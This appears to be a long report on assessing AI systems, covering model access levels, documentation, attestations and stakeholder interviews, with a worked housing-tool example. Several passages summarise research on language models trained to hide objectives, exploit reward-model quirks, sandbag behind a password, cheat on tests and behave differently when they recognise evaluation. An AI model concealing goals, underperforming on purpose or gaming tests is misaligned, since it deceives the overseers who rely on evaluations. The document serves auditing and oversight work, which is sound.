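With white-box access, an assessor can examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would affect its output). Gradients let the assessor search for failures by calculation, while an assessor without this access has to rely on trial and error. Activations can reveal information that the model uses or computes but does not include in its output.

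Casper and colleagues give the example of an assessor who suspects that a chatbot panders to users' political views. Querying the chatbot could show only that it did not pander in the conversations tried. An assessor with access to the model's activations, its internal state, can train a small program called a probe to detect from them whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the probes tried all fail, the model probably does not represent the difference, which is stronger evidence that it will not pander, though a better probe might still succeed.

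Goyal and colleagues tested two tasks where access to a model's internals should help. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the first task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A detector that saw only the yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it had. Its AUROC rose as the researchers revealed the model's raw score and then most of its inner layers.

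The other task was to detect lies told by four open language models of up to 72 billion parameters. Access to the activations nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Fairly limited access to the internals therefore gave most of the benefit on this task. But the gain depended on the kind of lie. With full access and the most training examples, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. An assessor can't assume that a detector validated on one kind of lie will catch other kinds.

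### A planted flaw and four teams

The best-known test of deeper access is reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers gave a language model a hidden flaw and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the flaw was.

The flaw came from a common method of training chatbots, in which a second model, called a reward model, scores the chatbot's answers and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. If the reward model has odd preferences, the chatbot can learn to satisfy them at the user's expense. Marks and colleagues wrote synthetic documents describing about 50 such preferences and trained the model on them, then trained it to exploit the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt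 the model, and their paper, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), gives examples of its habits, such as recommending films in answers about other subjects and writing whole numbers with needless decimal places. Each habit seems harmless alone, so the teams had to work out the common purpose behind them.

Three of the four teams succeeded. According to United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, the team that failed could only query the model, without access to its internals or training data. Some of the successful teams used a tool that separates a model's activations into more readable features, which led them from the strange behaviour to the documents about reward models. Searching the training data by meaning sometimes led to similar results.

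The experiment supports access to training data at least as well as it supports white-box access, for which it is often cited. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the teams' success largely to the samples of training data. The losing team had neither kind of access, and a single team's failure cannot show which kind it needed, or whether a more skilled team would have succeeded without either. The training data also described the preferences the model had learned to exploit, and a real developer's data would rarely explain a flaw so directly.

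Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which allowed it to repeat the test many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the puzzle in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to success. The researchers had used this puzzle while developing the agent, so these rates may overstate its ability.

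In their replication on an open model, Sheshadri and colleagues found that simple black-box methods failed once the model had learned to conceal its objective. One internal feature was active when the model exploited the reward model's preferences. It also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text, and the researchers ran no contest with human teams, so they could not say whether an assessor would have recognised the feature's significance.

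### Later tests of hidden behaviour

A single planted flaw is a narrow basis for comparing kinds of access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses per attempt.

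The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best black-box tool, which used another AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent was slightly less successful with white-box tools than with chat alone.

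The agent often failed to use good evidence. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, a white-box tool revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In other cases, misleading tool output led it to investigate problems that did not exist. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger model might interpret the same evidence better. The behaviours were also artificial and mostly tested on versions of one base model.

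Other work from 2026 had similar results. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in clinical models and gave an auditing agent three white-box tools. All three helped it find racial bias, but one made it worse at finding age bias. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) found that a language model writing audit reports readily cited internal evidence but often misused it. When the researchers shuffled the evidence so it no longer matched the case, the model could still produce a plausible report.

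Human experts have struggled too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities. One group prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on certain tests, and the other three were honest but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second group of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

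The assessors first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes to the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, wrongly accusing all three honest models of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and missing one of the two sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

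The second stage was more useful than its score suggests. Training on a single correctly answered question restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove concealment. But the method worked for an assessor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because that mainly requires seeing its full ability. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers to underperform unless a prompt contained a password, and they caution that such models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for other reasons. The study had only one investigating team, so it cannot provide a general detection rate.

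Deeper access gives assessors more ways to find a fault, but how much it helps depends on the fault, the tool and the assessor. The experiments support Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box testing can miss serious problems, but give less support to the idea that white-box access alone makes an assessor's report more trustworthy.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. It undermines the sampling calculation because, if a model behaves differently under test, its answers are not a sample of its normal behaviour. Three thousand clean answers might show only that the model behaves well when it recognises a test. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use, since it may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

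*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest, so the problem may grow as models improve.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. Some models' written reasoning includes remarks that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counting these remarks gives only a minimum estimate of how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

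The model's beliefs about a test's purpose may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates cases where a model suspects a test of its skill, such as keeping to a word limit, from those where it suspects a test of its safety. The total number of remarks voicing suspicion of a test can change while the number about safety tests stays the same. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

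An assessor with white-box access can partly check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test, which is hard to tell from outputs alone. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of all six models studied. This shows that the models' activations differ between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects behaviour. Other researchers, whose work Li and colleagues summarise, altered the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested and found that safety-related behaviour changed.

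More realistic tests would also help, and they require information about how people use the system. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes giving an automated assessor the instructions, tools and code from real deployments. In tests for cheating on programming tasks, a language model judge then labelled the test transcript as the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. In some high-stakes scenarios, the task itself was so implausible that the test still looked artificial in a realistic setting.

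The company that runs a stroke model or a simple recommender may recognise an assessor's account or test cases, so the assessor has to guard against that. The system itself does not detect that it is being tested.

### The developer's case against deeper access

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. A leaked model could give competitors trade secrets and let others misuse it. Charnock and colleagues point out that even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An assessor who tests safeguards will learn their weaknesses, which would help attackers if the findings leaked. Assessors who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Black-box access carries some of these risks too. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use ordinary queries to infer a model's properties or recover parts of its training data.

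Deeper access also takes up staff time. Employees have to set it up, supervise it and answer the assessor's questions, and those who know how may be busy preparing the same model for release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the assessment and using standard terms so that the parties don't have to negotiate from scratch.

The main technical safeguard is a controlled interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the assessor can submit analyses and receive the results but cannot copy the weights. If the assessor can run any analysis through the interface, Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In one proposed version, the assessor develops the tests on a mock model and the developer then runs them on the real one. Temporary accounts and activity logs can limit the risk further.

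If an interface is too restrictive, the assessor could work in a secure room at the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities in person. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules would add legal protection, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues also observe that AI companies regularly try to recruit researchers from their competitors, so a developer's own employees may be more likely than assessors to pass on its know-how.

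These safeguards make a blanket refusal hard to justify, but they still need development. Casper and colleagues describe designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem. Some combinations of results could allow an assessor to reconstruct the weights, so developers would need a way to object to particular requests and have a third party settle the dispute. Charnock and colleagues, who propose three levels of combined access and information called AL1 to AL3, conclude that companies can probably manage the risks. They base this largely on practice in other industries, not on trials with AI developers.

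If a developer still refuses to reveal internals, Goyal and colleagues suggest that the assessor negotiate for more queries or computing power instead. For a fairness estimate, the assessor may lose little by accepting. For lie detection, the exchange was usually worse. On average, a detector with 3,000 examples and no access to the inner layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a detector with 100 examples and access to one layer. On one of the four language models, however, extra examples made up for the missing access, so an assessor can't work out a fair exchange from tests on a different model.

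## Which documents does an assessor need, and how can they be checked?

An assessor needs access to documentation because testing alone cannot show what the developer meant the system to do, which data went into it or which faults the developer already knows about.

Suppose a software company sells a housing agency a tool that ranks applicants by how urgently they need a home. The company uses a larger developer's language model to extract facts from applicants' letters, then feeds those facts to its own small model, trained on the agency's past decisions. An assessor could learn a lot about how the tool ranks applicants by submitting thousands of invented applications. But only the design records would show that the company trained the small model to predict whom staff housed first, who may not be the people who needed a home most.

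| Record | Contents for the housing tool | Judgement it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | The definition of urgency, the facts that affect the ranking and their weights | Whether the tool measures what the agency wants |
| Training data | The years and offices the past decisions came from, and how the company cleaned them | Whether the tool may repeat old discrimination or fail people missing from the data |
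| Deployment settings | Instructions to the language model, cut-off scores, what staff see on screen | Whether test results apply to the tool as the agency runs it |
| Internal test results | Test cases, error rates for each group of applicants, failed tests | How well the tool performs, and whether the company looked for the right problems |
| Safeguards | Checks on the extracted facts, rules for staff review, appeals | Whether anyone would catch a wrong ranking before it cost an applicant a home |
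| Incident and change logs | Complaints, corrections, and the date and content of each update | Whether faults recur, and whether old test results still hold |

The records are most useful when read together. For example, a fairness test from March is weak evidence about the tool in December if the change log shows that the company switched to a new language model in June.

The EU AI Act's list of technical documentation, reproduced on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, is a good basis for a request even where the Act does not apply. It includes the reasons for the main design choices, the origin of the training data and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible. The developer must also explain why its performance measures suit the system. This explanation could expose a problem with the housing tool, because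 95% agreement with past decisions would be a poor measure of success if those decisions were unfair.

The list has gaps for an assessor. It requires a description of how the developer will monitor the system after sale, but not a log of actual incidents. It also covers only what the developer knows, so the agency would have to supply any settings it chose itself.

### Four types of information

A developer can answer a request for test results with one sentence or with the full report. Charnock and colleagues describe such differences with a taxonomy of four types of information and three levels of disclosure. They designed it for assessments of dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models, so it refers to "dual-use" data, meaning material with both harmless and dangerous uses.

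| Type | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; areas covered by safety training | Share of dual-use data, and how much got past the filters | Composition of the data; methods of collecting and filtering it; controlled searches |
| Deployment configurations | Standing instructions; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data; settings that control how the model picks its words | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
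| Internal evaluations | The company's assertions about its tests, including conflicting results | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and test transcripts |
| Safety mitigations | List of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident tracked | Design, thresholds and error rates of filters | Direct access to filters, and the data used to train refusals |

For the housing tool, minimal disclosure of internal evaluations might be a statement that the company compared ethnic groups and found no difference. Substantial disclosure would add how many applications the company tested, how it assigned people to groups and the margin of error. With the full report and the individual results, an assessor might discover that the company had left out every applicant whose letter was not in English.

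The taxonomy needs some additions for ordinary systems. It has no separate category for change logs, and for incidents it includes only a list of the types a company tracks, while an assessor of the housing tool would want records of the incidents themselves.

Developers' published descriptions are often less specific than any of these tiers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, describes the training data as public information, information from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It mentions "rigorous filtering" to maintain quality and reduce risks. An assessor can't predict from such a description what the model might have learned about a particular subject.

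Developers also worry about leaks of documents, especially those in the comprehensive tier. Charnock and colleagues warn that test transcripts may contain hazardous details, such as information about specific pathogens, and that rivals could copy methods of selecting data. They suggest redacting sensitive passages that are not central to the results, or restricting the riskiest reports to assessors with strong security. The housing company would have fewer dangerous secrets, but its test records would contain applicants' personal information, so it might also need to redact them or let the assessor read them on its premises.

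### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine information with model access in three levels.

- **AL1** gives the assessor black-box access, including to versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and mostly minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **AL2** adds grey-box access, non-public deployment settings and a detailed description of the developer's test methods. It might suit a model with significantly greater capabilities than the last one.
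- **AL3** adds white-box access, full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data. It might suit a case where the decision to release a model depends on the assessment.

The summary labels for these levels are slightly misleading. AL1 is labelled "minimal information", but it includes the design and error rates of safety filters, which the taxonomy classes as substantial. AL2 is labelled "substantial information", but it adds nothing about training data, because no leading company appears to have disclosed more than AL1 requires. An assessor with AL2 access could therefore know a lot about how the developer tested a model but very little about its training data. Anyone who reports an access level should also list the documents received.

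The levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Charnock and colleagues match each level to a standard in the Code, with AL1 as "best practice", meaning what model developers generally accept; AL2 as "the state of the art", meaning the forefront of research and technology; and AL3 as "more innovative" methods that go beyond that.

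The match is their interpretation. They acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement, that they relied on public information about current practice, and that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply. They do consider AL2 clearly within reach for leading companies today. The Code concerns developers of general-purpose models. It would therefore apply to the supplier of the housing tool's language model, if that supplier had signed, but not to the company that built the tool.

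More documents do not make up for shallow access to the model. For example, Charnock and colleagues write that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, would still be very hard to find through queries even with the full training data.

### When the deployer does not have the documents

The housing agency can hand over its settings, complaints and staff instructions, but probably not the training records of a tool it bought. The Norwegian resale platform was in the same position with its recommender. The housing company may not have everything either, because it bought the language model from someone else.

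*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes how quickly such gaps multiply. A company that gets a model through a cloud service may have a contract with the cloud provider but none with the model's developer or with the firms that supplied data for further training. Some inputs to a system stay fixed, while others, such as the documents it searches, may change continuously. An AI agent may also call an outside web service while running. If the housing tool looked up local rents this way, the operator of the rent website might not know that its data affected who got a home.

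The agency has the most leverage before it buys. Its contract could require the supplier to provide particular records, give notice of each update and answer an assessor's questions. The contract could also require the supplier to obtain similar commitments from its own suppliers, although a small software company may have little power to negotiate with the developer of a major language model. If the supplier won't give the agency confidential documents, it could show them to the assessor under a confidentiality agreement, and the agency would receive only the findings. Supplier staff could also run the assessor's tests on their own servers, which would help with questions that existing documents don't cover.

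If none of this works, the assessor can still test the whole tool with the agency's data, but should report which judgements lack support. For example, these tests could support a comparison of rankings by ethnic group, but not a conclusion about how the language model would handle letters in a language missing from the test cases.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

The AI Act will eventually make some of these records compulsory for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 11* page sets out the duty to prepare technical documentation, and its *Article 25* page covers the duties of suppliers. Neither duty applies yet, because the European Union postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. The dates below for high-risk systems come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of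 the Council* (2026), and those for general-purpose models from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

- **2 August 2025:** rules for new general-purpose models took effect. The Commission's power to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026.
- **2 December 2027:** documentation and supplier duties begin for systems whose use appears on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III.
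- **2 August 2028:** the same duties begin for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.
- **2 August 2030:** developers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if the system was on the market before the duties began.

In December 2026, the developer of the language model already has documentation duties, and the Code includes a standard form it can use to meet them. The housing company does not yet have to prepare the Annex IV documents. If its tool counts as high-risk and was in use before December 2027, the company could have until August 2030 to prepare them, unless it significantly changes the tool's design.

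Once the supplier rules apply, the company that markets a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts will need a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If someone puts an existing system to a high-risk use, the original company must share adequate technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The July amendments added fines for breaking either rule.

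Schnurr points out that the law does not specify what information suppliers must share. This lets different industries work out their own arrangements but also creates uncertainty. Suppliers that consider the duties excessive may refuse to sell to developers of high-risk systems, including useful medical ones. This is plausible, though Schnurr offers no evidence that suppliers have withdrawn. The series in which the paper appeared received support or input from Microsoft, Apple and Booking.com, some of which would have to share information under these rules. According to the paper, the companies bear no responsibility for its contents.

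An independent assessor will not automatically benefit, because the documentation is for national authorities and "notified bodies", the organisations officially appointed to check products, and the supplier agreements help the company that markets the system. An assessor hired by the agency would still depend on a contract for access. Smaller companies may also use a simplified form, so their documents could be less detailed than the full list suggests.

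### Checking the documents

An assessor can start by looking for gaps in the documentation. Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, tested whether AI could help. They drafted documentation for two open-source systems, one for assessing credit and one for estimating medical expenses, and compared the AI's judgements of completeness with those of three legal experts. A tool that first retrieved the relevant passages agreed moderately with the experts. ChatGPT alone did poorly, especially on longer documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would probably do better. But finding a section on bias tests shows only that the developer wrote one, so the assessor still has to check whether what it says is true.

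**An assessor can check the documents against code and logs.** If the housing company's design document says the ranking excludes postcodes, the assessor can check the list of inputs in the code. The language model might still pass on an applicant's neighbourhood from a letter, so the assessor should also read some of the extracted facts. The assessor can use logs to check claims about what people do. If the company claims that staff review every ranking, but the logs show them approving each one within three seconds, the review is too brief to be much of a safeguard.

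An assessor can check reported results by rerunning the tests with the same test cases, settings and version of the tool. A model that always gives the same output for the same input should reproduce the reported figures exactly. A language model's answers may vary between runs, so the assessor also needs to know how many runs the company did and how much the results varied. Charnock and colleagues note that lasting access to one version lets outsiders repeat a test and makes it harder for a developer to report only its best runs. They also warn that some developers report results only with safeguards switched on.

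A successful rerun confirms the figure, but the test may have been badly chosen. If the company never included applicants with disabilities, the rerun will give the same reassuring result and miss any problems that affect them. Full transcripts help the assessor find such gaps because they show what the company asked and how the system responded. The assessor should then add new cases.

There are too many housing decisions to read them all, but an assessor can draw a random sample and trace each case from the applicant's letter to the extracted facts, the ranking and the final decision. The assessor should choose the sample, since the company might choose its tidiest files. If 300 randomly chosen records contain no errors, the assessor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, by the same arithmetic as for clean test queries.

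An assessor can sample an incident log to check whether its entries are accurate, but this won't show whether any incidents are missing. To find omissions, the assessor has to start from another source, such as complaints and successful appeals in the agency's files, and check whether each one appears in the company's log. The agency's files are also harder for the company to alter than its own.

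Every test report should identify the version tested, and the assessor should confirm that it matches the one in use. For software files, the assessor can do this easily by comparing hashes, which are digital fingerprints that change whenever the file changes. If the language model runs on its developer's servers, the housing company may have only a version name and the developer's promise not to change the model behind that name. Versions can also change during an assessment. Charnock and colleagues observe that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the assessors' version differs substantially from the final product.

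### What an attestation can replace

If an assessor cannot verify a fact with these checks, or the developer will not release the evidence, the assessor may have to accept an attestation, which is a company's formal statement that something is true.

The best-known example in AI is the 2025 pre-release assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. METR ran its own tests and used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not deliberately underperforming. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

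OpenAI's staff might have known of a result that would overturn METR's conclusions, and METR could not rule this out by further testing. That statement made it less likely, because a specific denial could damage OpenAI's reputation if it was false and this came out. But the statement could not replace the internal results. OpenAI could truthfully report no contradiction after a hundred demanding tests or after three weak ones, and METR could not tell which from the statement alone. Charnock and colleagues put yes-or-no attestations about internal tests in their minimal tier.

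Readers of METR's report had even less information, because METR redacted the checklist's specific wording. Sato, replying for METR on the forum LessWrong, said the redactions did not affect the conclusions. METR has continued to combine attestations with direct evidence. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated written answers to key claims, along with access to the model and its raw reasoning.

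The housing company could reasonably attest that it knows of no serious complaints beyond those in its log, since no document can prove that. It should not offer an attestation in place of a fairness report that it could hand over. A useful attestation would name the version of the tool, the period covered, the records searched and the person responsible. "We take fairness seriously and have found no significant issues" would be almost worthless, because the assessor could not tell what would make it false.

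How much an assessor can trust a statement also depends on the consequences of making a false one. The EU's AI Office can seek fines for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests, and it can inspect premises, copy records and question staff. Those powers cover AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The housing tool falls outside both groups, and a private assessor has no such powers. The agency's contract could partly make up for this by treating a false attestation as a breach that entitles the agency to claim compensation or cancel the purchase.

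## Which people must an assessor talk to, and what can they add?

An assessor who talks to the people who build and use a system can hear about problems that nobody wrote down, whereas an attestation can only answer a question the assessor already knew to ask. These conversations are much weaker evidence of how well the system performs. People forget, guess and protect their own work, so the assessor has to check what they say.

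### What documents leave out

The design records of the imagined tool for ranking housing applicants may show that the company trained its model to predict whom staff housed first, but may not show that it originally tried to predict who would become homeless without help and gave up because the data were poor. The deployment settings show what appears on a caseworker's screen, but not whether the caseworker looks at it or what happens when the tool ranks an obviously desperate family near the bottom.

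Suppliers tend to describe what a product is for much better than how they made it or how well it works. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 forms that suppliers had completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. The form has 23 open questions about an AI product. Sixteen suppliers got the top mark for describing the intended use and its limits, while 22 got the bottom mark for describing their training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. Some suppliers said in interviews that they saw the form as a chance to stand out from competitors. The forms were voluntary and many were public, so a confidential file for an assessor would probably contain more.

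Internal records also have gaps simply because writing things down is often optional. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study of a national space research centre, eight of ten interviewees said that staff recorded the lessons of failures informally and at their own discretion. All of them said that teams passed on this knowledge by talking, and senior developers carried much of it in their heads. AI projects have similar gaps. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) cites a field study in which poor records of how a team chose its model's inputs and performance measures left the evaluation results ambiguous. The review also finds that documentation has become more standardised, but practitioners struggle to keep it up to date when models change quickly. According to *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), people rely more on the project's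 "oral history" when the reasons for a design are lost.

Written records are especially likely to leave out abandoned attempts. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes how scientists omit failed experiments and rejected approaches from their articles to tell a cleaner story. A developer who writes a design document afterward may do the same. Asking about abandoned attempts can show an assessor what to test. If the housing company dropped an early version because it ranked disabled applicants too low, the assessor knows to check the current version for the same problem.

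### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim and colleagues, a team at Carnegie Mellon University in the US, built their assessment method around interviews. The assessor starts by finding the people who fill six roles:

- Leaders set the organisation's goals and policies.
- Designers turn a business or policy need into a technical problem.
- Developers prepare the data and train the model.
- Deployers pilot the system and fit it into existing work. In this framework they are staff, whereas elsewhere "deployer" means the whole organisation that uses the system.
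- End-users act on the output.
- Impacted communities are the people whom the system affects, along with their advocates.

One person can hold several roles. The assessor then draws up a responsibility matrix, a grid with a row for each role and a column for each stage of the system's life. The stages run from deciding whether the system is worth building, through data collection, modelling and testing, to deployment and monitoring. Each cell records how involved that role was at that stage, which helps the assessor decide which stages to ask each person about. The researchers left the cells empty in their published grid because involvement varies between systems.

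Besides interviewing these people, the assessor collects data, source code, models and documentation. The interviews and this material are used to fill in the four-level scoring matrix, called a maturity matrix, which covers 41 topics. According to DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, the framework's template for the final report, process scores come from the interviews and outcome scores from the collected material. One topic is how the organisation would respond if the system caused harm. A team that had never considered this would get 1, the lowest score, for process. A team that had a procedure for reverting to an earlier version, but may never have tested it, would get 2 for outcome.

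The final step is to rate each stage, and then the whole system, on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | When a stage receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate access to perform the evaluation | The assessor could not score at least one topic |
| 2 | Below the industry's baseline | At least one topic scored 1 |
| 3 | Meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice | The lowest topic score was 2 |
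| 4 | Meets best practice | Every topic scored 3 or 4 |

The whole system receives the rating of its lowest stage, so an assessor can't hide a serious weakness in an average. But a single missing document can reduce the overall rating to "inadequate access", even if the assessor has already found that the system fails on something else. A company that expects a bad mark might then prefer to withhold a document. A careful reader could still find the failure in the individual scores, which the report also includes, but someone who reads only the overall rating would miss it.

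### Why developers and users answer different questions

The interview protocol, which DSSG publishes online, has general questions for everyone and specific questions for each role. The examples below are shortened, and the last column applies them to the imagined housing tool.

| Role | Question | What the answer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | What alternatives without AI did you consider? | Whether more caseworkers would have solved the problem |
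| Designer | How did you turn the real-world problem into an AI problem? | Why "urgent" came to mean "housed first in the past" |
| Developer | How did you handle missing values? | What the tool assumes when an applicant leaves a box blank |
| Deployer | How do you know when to go back to an earlier version? | Whether anyone has set a limit on acceptable errors |
| End-user | How do you use the output to make a decision? | Whether the ranking decides the case or only sets the reading order |
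| Affected person | How do you think this model can impact you? | Whether applicants know that a tool ranks them |

Developers and users each know things that the other group cannot easily see. Suppose the developer explains that the tool fills in an average income when an applicant leaves that box blank. The caseworkers who use the tool would have no way of knowing this. But an experienced caseworker might know, as the developer does not, that people often leave the box blank because they have just lost their job. An assessor would have to talk to both to realise that the tool may treat newly unemployed applicants as if they had an average income.

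However, the protocol has nine main questions specifically for developers and eleven for deployers, though only one for end-users. Optional follow-ups for end-users cover how the tool fits into their day and whether they helped to design or test it. None covers what they do when the output is wrong, although the protocol includes a question for leaders about what would make them shut the system down. An assessor should add a question about a specific event, such as "When did the tool last get a case wrong, and what did you do?" If a caseworker can't remember any mistakes, the tool may be excellent, or the caseworker may not be checking its output.

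The framework also has no separate role for high-level users, the experienced or senior staff who know which decisions the system informs. At the imagined agency, a senior caseworker could say whether managers use the rankings to set budgets as well as to allocate homes, and how the work has changed since the agency started using the system. A new recruit could not make that comparison, but would know whether the training was clear. The assessor needs to talk to both, and should note how long each person has used the system.

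An assessor who interviews only one user, however senior, will learn almost nothing about how users' views differ. In a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 39 social workers from 17 councils discussed AI tools that transcribe meetings and draft case notes. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that they varied widely in how accurate they thought the tools were and who they thought was responsible for oversight. A passage quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* adds that they also differed significantly in their ideas of a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks the tool's work. These differences matter because *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) warns that failing to review the notes properly could have serious consequences.

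### What the two pilots found

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on the public agency's housing tool and the private firm's document-tagging tool. Besides the seven people at the agency, they interviewed four employees of the firm: a designer, a developer, someone who was both developer and deployer, and a leader.

| Problem | System | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Business pressure to be seen using AI drove the project, with scant evidence that it was technically feasible | Tagging | Leader |
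| No central team set standards for documentation | Tagging | Leader |
| The team did not properly consult the staff who would use the tool | Tagging | Designer |
| Three successive teams had developed the tool | Housing | One of the three who designed, developed and deployed it |
| Staff could not get concrete information about the tool's effects | Housing | End-user |

These are mostly problems of organisation, which an assessor would be unlikely to find by testing a model. The firm's leader was unusually frank, saying that the business wanted "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain", a motive unlikely to appear in a project's official statement of purpose. Yet assessors seldom seem to involve people at this level. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing AI systems, found a role for developers in 46.6% of the documents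 and for end-users in 39.7%, but for management in only 10.3%.

Some of the findings rest on second-hand accounts. The leader who explained why the tagging project began had no part in the original decision and joined later to help with modelling difficulties. The leader may well have been right about the motive, but an assessor should confirm it with somebody who was there. The designer said that nobody had asked for the tool, but the researchers interviewed none of its intended users. The tool's poor reception during testing gives the designer's claim some support.

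### When people leave or forget

Staff turnover caused gaps in knowledge at both organisations. Because the housing agency had gone through successive teams, there may have been no current employee who could explain every early choice. The people who stayed had trouble remembering, and one end-user said it "felt a little messy" to answer questions about stages they had worked on long before.

Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors should start early, ideally while the organisation is still deciding whether to build the system, because people still remember their reasons and mistakes are cheaper to fix. They argue that an early assessment would have made the tagging tool a less costly failure. This is plausible, since an assessor could have discovered in a week or two that the intended users did not want it. But the project's leaders were under pressure to do something with AI and might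 have gone ahead anyway.

Most outside assessors arrive after the system is in use. They can ask for a list of everyone who has worked on it, including former staff, with the dates each person was involved. The list shows which decisions no current employee witnessed. If the deployer's contract with the supplier allows it, the assessor could contact former staff. Otherwise, a long-serving senior developer may be the best source, as at the space research centre, but one person's memory of someone else's decision is weak evidence.

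### How well the pilots tested the method

The pilots covered only half of the framework. The researchers relied on interviews alone, so they had none of the material that is supposed to support the outcome scores. Under their own rules, both systems would apparently have received "inadequate access". The researchers describe this as part of a wider problem, since outsiders often can't get such material unless the law requires it.

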